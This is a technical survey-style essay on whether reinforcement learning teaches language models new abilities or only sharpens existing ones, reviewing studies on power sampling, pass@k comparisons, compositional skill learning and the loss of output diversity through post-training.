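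Nobody can compute p(y)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their algorithm extends an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. Ten times per block, it picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the base model. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

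| Method | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and outperformed it on programming. Its pass@k was also higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. But lowering the temperature alone gave two thirds of the gain on MATH-500. Much of GRPO's apparent gain there therefore comes from comparing it with a model sampled at full randomness.

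Later work weakened the result. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show that existing samplers do not come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In effect, the samplers search for likely answers, and a simpler method that periodically keeps the likeliest partial answers reproduces most of the gains. Talwar and colleagues also finetuned models to match the power distribution more closely, but this beat low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. A modest amount of this finetuning raised pass@k, so mild sharpening does not necessarily reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

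The most likely answer can also be a poor target. When Mittal and colleagues rewarded likelihood, their model drifted toward short answers, which they attribute to every additional token lowering a text's probability. Calculating likelihood over a fixed number of tokens raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 from 19.6% to 60.0%. Less thorough sharpening worked well on these easier problems. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial answers at each step, reached 69.2% without training, compared with 66.9% for training on correctness.

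On harder competition problems, the order reversed. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, beam search and power sampling both did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness raised pass@1 and pass@k. All the models in this comparison had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less to gain from further sharpening.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided that problem by starting from true base models. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, and it gave no consistent gain on AIME. These shares are lower than Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to a base model already sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

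They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Part of the effect came from the first word, since making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the score was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check its work, lowered the score to 4.5%.

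Sharpening cannot explain these results, because the useful tokens were by definition not the base model's first choices. Elicitation still can, since the base model may give those tokens a fair probability as second or third choices. The evidence therefore supports a version of premise 2 in which reinforcement learning selects among answers the base model can already produce, using the reward to tell which are right.

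The difference from sharpening is large for rare behavior, because power sampling with α = 4 would cut the probability of the balanced answer about cars from one in a hundred to about one in 15 million.

### From crossing curves to "nothing new was learned"

In recent measurements, the base model and the RL-trained model mostly score about the same when each gets 256 attempts per problem (k = 256). Even if the base model clearly overtook the RL-trained model as the number of attempts grew, that would not show that the RL-trained model had learned nothing new.

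| Study | Model and problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen2.5 7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| Zhou | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 34.5% → 74.1% | 96.2% → 97.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, AIME | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, AIME | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo 2 1B, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% |

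The number of problems a model can solve may stay the same even as it gains some and loses others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, some of these became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before.

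They argue that a decline at large k should be expected whether or not a model learns something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 1. Further training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model more confident and so harm its performance on other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model can still learn from such problems in this setup because a wrong answer earns −1, which lowers the probability of the sampled mistakes. Zhou's remedy also raised pass@256 above the base model's, although it took nearly the opposite approach and protected such problems from training.

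The newly solvable problems are not firm evidence of new ability either. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts. Across two sets of 256 attempts by the same model, about a quarter of such problems would appear to become solvable, and another quarter would appear to become unsolvable. A convincing test needs many more attempts on the problems that appear to change.

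The choice of k can also reverse the result. In Bangera and Gupta's model, pass@32 appeared to fall during training although pass@256 rose. Lucky guesses also matter more as k grows, and they favor the model with more varied answers. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the trained model 8.0, so the base model had more chances to guess the right one. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues reduce this concern, but they cover only a few dozen problems.

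The effect of longer training depends on what the additional training consists of. Chen, Zheng and colleagues made 20 passes over the same problems. Between the 5th and the 20th, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This is evidence against more repetition, but it does not predict the effect of more varied problems. *Ring-Zero*, a 2026 report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Comparing only the middle and the end of that run would show sharpening but miss the earlier expansion.

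Finally, nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers to self-contained questions. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might go beyond the base model through interaction with an environment over many turns. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets information that its earlier samples did not contain. Comparing repeated independent answers does not test whether reinforcement learning can use such information to go beyond the base model.

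## Evidence that reinforcement learning produces behavior the base model did not show

A model that solves a problem every time after reinforcement learning may only be doing more often what its base model did once in a thousand attempts. To show that the training produced new behavior, researchers have to establish what the base model could already do, either by sampling it many times or by setting a task it cannot have learned. The experiments that report new behavior differ most in how strictly they check this.

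### Learning to combine known skills

To control what the model knew, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solve problems with the definitions in view, then finetuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. Afterwards the model could apply func_16 from memory, but this training included no examples of applying one function to the result of another.

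The next stage used nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), hid the function definitions, and rewarded only the correct final string. The researchers trained on combinations of some functions and tested on combinations of the others. The model learned to combine functions only when training rewarded it for combining them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. After reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy was about 90% on single functions, but below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting.

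Imitation did much worse when trained on the same pairs of functions. The imitation method was rejection finetuning, in which a model trains only on its own correct answers. It reached 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning. On problems with three functions, it never exceeded 2.6%, compared with 27% for reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. On easy problems, training mainly made existing successes more frequent, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On deeper nestings, where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, it raised pass@k substantially. Averaging over a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide this gain. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, provided the model had first learned Countdown's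 basic skills. After training on string combinations, such a model solved 35% of three-number puzzles without practising any Countdown combinations.

Although these combinations of functions were new to Llama 3.1, its training data had already included plenty of code with nested calls, which are a way of combining functions. The model must also have solved some two-function problems before reinforcement learning, or there would have been no reward to learn from.

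*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrains a transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol rewrites, so unknown pretraining data can't explain its results. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more samples. Rejection finetuning helped early and then stalled.

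### Skills that reinforcement learning did not supply

Training a model on separate skills does not usually teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but in almost all cases failed problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed to combine skills because their training never rewarded doing so.

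*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, with training it on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved both kinds of task, while training on single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest for a task that splits a list, processes the halves separately and merges the results. The model performed each operation in this task almost perfectly, but after training on single operations, its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to near zero as the lists grew longer.

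Their theory explains why near-perfect parts are not enough. If ε is the error rate on single steps, they prove that

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C·ε

where C measures how much more often each situation arises in the whole task than in single-step practice. For a task of T steps that the model has some chance of completing, C is at least T, so a 1% error per step guarantees no better than a 20% failure rate over 20 steps. Situations that never occur in single-step practice, such as choosing which of two branches to continue, make the bound useless.

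The gains were further limited when a task required skills missing from training. A model trained to build search trees from single numbers improved only slightly at building them from points in two dimensions, which requires a new splitting operation. Training directly on the harder task helped much more. Gains were also modest when the same problems appeared as stories about clinic appointments or space travel. These experiments measured accuracy rather than pass@k, so they show how far training generalizes, but not whether the starting model could already produce the sequences given enough attempts.

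Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested whether a model would discover a method missing from its finetuning data through reinforcement learning. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forward. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backward. They finetuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,048 solutions that worked forward, backward, or either way at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

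The three models were then trained with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and neither learned the method it lacked. The model that had seen both methods passed 95% by learning which one suited each problem. The three datasets were the same size and gave the same initial score, so the difference came from the variety of the imitation data. This is good evidence that narrowly selected imitation data can limit later tuning, but not that a larger quantity of it does.

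### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual order of training causes sharpening. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints during training. They then trained each checkpoint with reinforcement learning directly, with supervised finetuning, or with finetuning followed by reinforcement learning.

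Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from about 2% to 18% at a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens. Pass@32 rose as well. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning, although it used only final answers.

When supervised finetuning came first, it raised pass@32. Reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues suggest that finetuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little to discover. This cannot explain all sharpening, because Yue and colleagues also found it in base models with no separate finetuning stage. For those models, Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that the pretraining data had included similar problems.

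The small number of attempts limits the evidence for expansion. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has a pass@32 of only 28%. If training raises the success rate to 20%, pass@32 becomes 99.9%, even though the base model would probably have solved it within a few hundred attempts. The earliest results also depended on luck. Some training runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed, and the reported scores come from runs that worked. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@1 barely improved and pass@32 fell.

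On the harder MATH benchmark, direct reinforcement learning still scored lower than finetuning followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original model. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics, gained much more, and direct reinforcement learning then matched supervised finetuning. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

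More relevant imitation data therefore extended what later training could achieve, the opposite of what the argument about scale implies. Varied demonstrations also helped. Supervised finetuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32 when each problem came with about 23 worked solutions instead of one. However, finetuning lowered scores on tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

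### A search agent that gathers its own evidence

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might take agents that interact with an environment beyond what the base model can do. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, provides evidence on this suggestion. Its agent searches a document collection, reads the results, and summarizes its history when it grows too long. One version learned to write biomedical reports. Because these reports receive partial credit, the researchers measured the best score in k attempts instead of pass@k. After three rounds of training, a single attempt scored as well as the starting model's best of eight, and the best of two beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

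This is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not do the task. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, had also already been through post-training, so the comparison is weak evidence of what its base model could do.

Databricks also tracked results on individual questions for a second version of its agent, which had to identify a person or thing from many clues. The trained agent solved, at least some of the time, 37% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts. The researchers had removed these questions from the training set, so the agent must have learned something from the remaining questions that helped with them. Chance probably explains part of the figure, because a model with a low success rate can still fail sixteen times in a row.

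Another test indicates that most of this version's gain came from learning to choose better what to keep from earlier searches. The starting model scored 0.44 when it did both the searching and the summarizing. The score rose to 0.54 when the trained agent took over only the summarizing, and to 0.46 when it took over only the searching. The trained agent scored 0.57 doing both.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

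Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, attribute reinforcement learning's usual failure to expand a model's range of behavior partly to short training. They report that prolonged training found strategies that the starting model did not reach even with extensive sampling. Graphcore Research's summary, also titled *ProRL*, describes tasks on which the trained model kept its lead even when both models were allowed many attempts per problem. But according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, progress slowed after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to decline. NVIDIA's researchers instead increased the number of attempts per problem during training.

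A teacher can supply correct solutions to problems that a model fails to solve. In each of three training rounds, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*) sampled a model up to 256 times per problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers finetuned the model on the solutions before running GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

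The method tested by Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR changed it by an average of −0.5 points, though individual results ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 18. Cai and colleagues report that 226 of the 538 problems the starting models had failed became solvable. These counts are not entirely reliable, since one model's pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems but the count lists 86.

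The experiment did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the teacher's contribution is unclear. The starting scores also look too low. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a pass@256 of only 23% and 12% on two years of AIME problems, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for a base model of the same family and size on a larger set. The test setup, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, may have lowered the starting models' scores, and some of the gain may have come from adapting to that setup.

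### Predicting the result from the starting model

Qu argues that determining whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities requires knowing the base model's state on the task. Two measurements describe that state. One is effective support, estimated by pass@k at the largest k that compute allows. The other is primitive coverage, which is how reliably the model performs each component skill when given the intermediate result and told the next operation. Qu scores primitive coverage by the weakest component because one unreliable step can ruin a solution.

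Together they define three regimes:

- Amplification: the model has the component skills and already produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning should raise pass@1 substantially and pass@k at large k only a little.
- Composition-limited: the model has the skills but rarely or never assembles them. If reinforcement learning succeeds, both pass@1 and pass@k at large k should rise. If successes are too rare to reward, the model first needs worked combinations, easier problems or partial rewards.
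- Acquisition-limited: a component skill is missing or unreliable, and the model probably needs supervised training before reinforcement learning can help.

If a model produces complete solutions but seems to lack the separate skills they require, Qu suspects the measurement. The model may be using another method or a memorized answer, or the test of those skills may be faulty. Another test is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and see how often it finishes. A large improvement suggests that the model has trouble assembling the solution.

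To test the framework, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 52941 into 29415 and then 59415. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Some models learned only F beforehand and others learned both. Some models in each group then studied 100 or 300 worked examples of combining the operations. All received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a completely correct sequence. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" figures are averages over three runs.

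| Earlier training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

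The models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems before reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Both could learn once they were given a hundred worked examples of combining F and G. These examples raised Qwen3's pass@1 to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

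Gemma seems to be an exception, but its training records show that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning therefore had some successes to reward. If Gemma solved each of those 6 problems only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there was a 64% chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail, so the test was too small to reliably detect such rare successes.

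Primitive coverage, the measure of component skills, predicted the results less well. Models that had learned only F and then trained on 300 worked combinations of F and G still failed almost every time they had to perform G alone. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved them. Effective support alone would have predicted nearly all the results, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not establish that primitive coverage adds anything to it. Learning both operations first did make the worked combinations more useful. After training on the same 300 combinations, Qwen3 had a pass@64 of 89% if it had first learned both operations and 3% if it had learned only F.

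### Whether the three regimes reconcile the evidence

Much of the conflicting evidence fits Qu's framework. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested could solve most problems within a few hundred attempts, so amplification should dominate there. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, supervised finetuning gave the model more complete solutions, and later reinforcement learning sharpened the model's abilities instead of expanding them. Their earliest checkpoints produced few successes to reward, and some runs from those checkpoints failed. The model made little progress on the two-dimensional search trees of He and colleagues, which required a skill it lacked.

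Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model for solving problems that nested two functions, which it could already do sometimes. The model then improved on deeper nestings, which it had almost never solved. Reinforcement learning therefore needs some successes on the training problems, but they need not be on the same problems that the model eventually learns to solve.

The forward-only model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues solved about 60% of the problems overall. If it was nearly perfect on the problems suited to its method, it must have solved about 20% of the others. Amplifying those successes should have raised that share, but reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Guessing among eleven possible answers would succeed 9% of the time, so some of the successes were probably lucky guesses. The rest came from a method that the model could not learn to carry out reliably on those problems.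 A model's success rate before reinforcement learning can therefore overstate how much useful behavior there is to reinforce.

The framework also doesn't explain the 39-point drop in pass@256 that Zhou measured on rarely solved problems. When training amplifies existing behavior, the framework predicts little improvement at large k, not a loss. Such losses seem to occur when training on one problem changes the weights that the model uses for another, and neither of Qu's measurements captures this effect.

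The match with published work also provides only weak support, because Qu assigned the regimes after the results were known and has no principled way to set the thresholds between them. The direct tests used small models and two simple operations.

Premise 2 holds only in a weaker form. Reinforcement learning needs some success to reinforce, but training on easier problems can lead to success on harder ones that the base model practically never solved. In the example about cars, a base model might argue each side well but almost never present both. It could perhaps learn to present both on less divisive questions, where it sometimes does so already, and then do the same on more divisive ones. These experiments do not show this, because they reward correct or complete answers rather than balanced ones. If it worked, the imitation data would need to contain good arguments for each side, and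 more imitation data could make alignment easier.

### Proofs that were in no training set

An AI model that proves an open mathematical problem cannot have copied the proof from its training data, but the proof may still be within the range of the base model, which also writes sentences that nobody has written before. To find out which stage of training made the proof possible, someone would have to give the same problem to the model as it stood after each stage, with the same tools and number of attempts. Even that might not settle whether the model gained a new ability, because a later stage might only have made it more reliable at steps it could already do. If a proof needs 40 correct choices in a row, a model that makes each one correctly half the time would complete it about once in a trillion attempts, while a model that is right 95% of the time would complete it about once in eight.

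## How much variety is lost after pretraining

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. This isn't enough to support premise 1, because GPT-5.5 has been through post-training and its base model might name many cities. To find out when the variety was lost, researchers have to measure the same model after each stage of training.

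### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this for 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, the open model family that Ettinger and colleagues documented. All 13 have 7 billion parameters. Twelve of them descend from the thirteenth, the base model, along three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised finetuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
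- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their finetuning data came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, code, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of answers to the same prompt, where e_i is a vector representing answer i. It is near 0 when the answers all mean the same thing. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

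| Line | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

A second measure, the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On story prompts, the Think line's wording became more varied, with its score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A third measure, how often answers contradict one another, fell on most tasks but by varying amounts.

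The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because training changed them less than it changed Think and Instruct. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56%, while Think solved 93% and Instruct 80%. A judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's about half the time, and chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

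The Instruct line's finetuning started from the Think model after it had lost 62% of its variety, not from the base model, so its −38% is the net result of two rounds of finetuning. The two lines also differ in format and in the type of task they trained on, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their losses to the number of sources alone. All the models are the same size, and the main comparison used a single sampling temperature, 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues checked the effect of that temperature only on the base model, whose semantic diversity was 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended settings. That difference is too small to explain the losses in the table, but the tuned models might respond differently to temperature.

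### Finetuning is also imitation

These results weaken one common argument for premise 1, because a narrow chatbot can have a much more varied base model. On a related measure, Wu and Farnia's base models scored only about 8% to 12% below their training text. The two studies' sampling methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the fall from 3.4 to 1.8 suggests that most of the narrowness users see arises after pretraining.

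Yet supervised finetuning is also imitation training, and it caused the largest loss in the table. The loss more likely came from two related teachers answering in similar ways than from the amount of data, since 2.3 million examples are few compared with the 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. Premise 1 therefore seems right about one of the four kinds of scaling, the narrower selection of data.

The next step in the Instruct line supports this reading. Training on another 2.2 million imitation examples, from more varied sources, brought semantic diversity back up from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Because the study used only one base model, it cannot show whether a larger one, or one trained for longer, would have lost more diversity.

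### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers by measuring semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. The table shows both scores for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

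| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
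| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for most tasks. Their share for MBPP is only 38%, which these scores do not support. The HumanEval figure is uncertain because the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems within 16 attempts. The base model's correct answers also come disproportionately from problems that are easy for it, so the two "correct" columns do not cover quite the same problems.

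A real loss of variety among correct answers does not necessarily reduce what later training can reach. On the geometry problems, pass@16 rose from 50% in the base model to 63% in Instruct and 60% in Think. It rose or stayed about level on seven of the eight tasks with reported results. It fell only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 28.5% to about 19% in both Instruct and Think. The tuned models gave fewer different answers to these questions, and often gave the misconception.

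### Contested questions

PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and controversial subjects, is the task closest to the question about cars. Semantic diversity on PRISM fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines. In Think, 75 of those 78 points were lost during supervised finetuning. Karouzos and colleagues warn that narrow training data could impose a single perspective on questions where people legitimately disagree.

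That is a real danger, but a score near zero is not enough to show that it has happened. A model that always presented both sides of the argument about cars would also score near zero, even though it would be doing what the developer wanted. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their measure which perspectives have disappeared.

On PRISM, the contradiction score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, where a score above 1 means that a model's answers contradict one another more often than they agree. Think's answers had become similar in content but still contradicted one another in places, which could mean that several positions survived or only that the model was inconsistent. PRISM was also not typical of its category, since Think kept 52% of the base model's diversity on WildBench, which Karouzos and colleagues place in the same group.

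### What preference tuning adds

The earlier evidence mostly concerned preference tuning. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than after supervised finetuning. They found no meaningful difference in the measure of contradiction, or in any measure in their initial tests on following instructions. They compared RLHF only with the finetuned model, so they could not have detected a loss during supervised finetuning, where Think lost most.

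Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who compare answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more likely more helpful. If this taste adds α·ln π0(y|x) to the true reward, the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

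In the earlier example, a list of arguments was nine times as common as a dialogue between two residents, and equal rewards did not change that ratio. When α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio rises to 81 to 1, although the two forms are equally good. Pretraining determines which form is typical, and the raters' preference for typical text then makes the other form rare.

The formula also predicts that a stronger penalty preserves more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found that raising the penalty lowered the variety of summaries further. The optimum therefore does not describe what happened in those runs.

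*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* found that preference-tuned models scored higher than both base models and models with supervised finetuning alone on a measure that gives credit only for variety among valid outputs. The researchers asked models for 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs as different if their results differed. Preference-tuned models also scored higher on stories, where a language model was the judge.

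Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the finetuned ones did. They still produced more variety overall because far more of their programs were valid. Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them different, and another writes 25, of which 18 are different. The second repeats itself more but gives a developer twice as many different programs to choose from.

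### Whether prompting brings the variety back

A simple prompt can recover some of the answers that go missing after post-training, so post-training did not erase them. Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several responses at once, each with its probability. On poems, stories and jokes, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The more capable models gained more.

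The method also reproduced frequencies from pretraining data. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When asked for a distribution instead, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12).

The request for probabilities may not be the important part of this prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared it with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. In lists of up to 100 answers, the plain request produced 92% of the valid answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o. When the prompt also asked for probabilities, the figures were 94% and 87%. With either prompt, the models could produce nearly all the answers. A list makes the task easier, though, because the earlier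 answers stay in the model's context and help it avoid repeats.

Changing the sampling settings works less well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found that a few valid tokens take most of the probability, while the other valid tokens rank lower and are mixed in with invalid ones. Raising the temperature therefore brings in invalid answers along with the missing valid ones, and a cutoff such as top-p either admits invalid tokens or discards valid ones.

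The losses multiply over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider the case where token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next and all valid tokens rank above invalid ones. They prove that when the temperature is low enough to make invalid outputs vanishingly rare, the effective share of valid outputs the model can reach is at most about 2^(−m), where m is the number of points at which the text could validly continue in more than one way. With ten such points, the share is at most about 0.1%.

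The valid answers were still in the distribution. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to name a random state, keeping exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones let it produce every state, about equally often, and nothing else. Ordinary cutoffs failed because they could not identify where the valid tokens ended. On open-ended prompts, a filter that used a judge's verdicts to remove invalid tokens from the first two steps raised average semantic diversity to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. Larger models ranked valid tokens slightly better on average, so this test gives no evidence that good answers rank lower as models grow.

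Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that nobody can restore the variety at inference time alone. They base this mainly on making the Think models answer without reasoning first, which left variety low on most tasks. But for summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The quality of these summaries fell, with the judge preferring them to the reference ones 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. On PRISM, diversity barely moved, from 0.091 to 0.102. They did not try asking for several answers at once.

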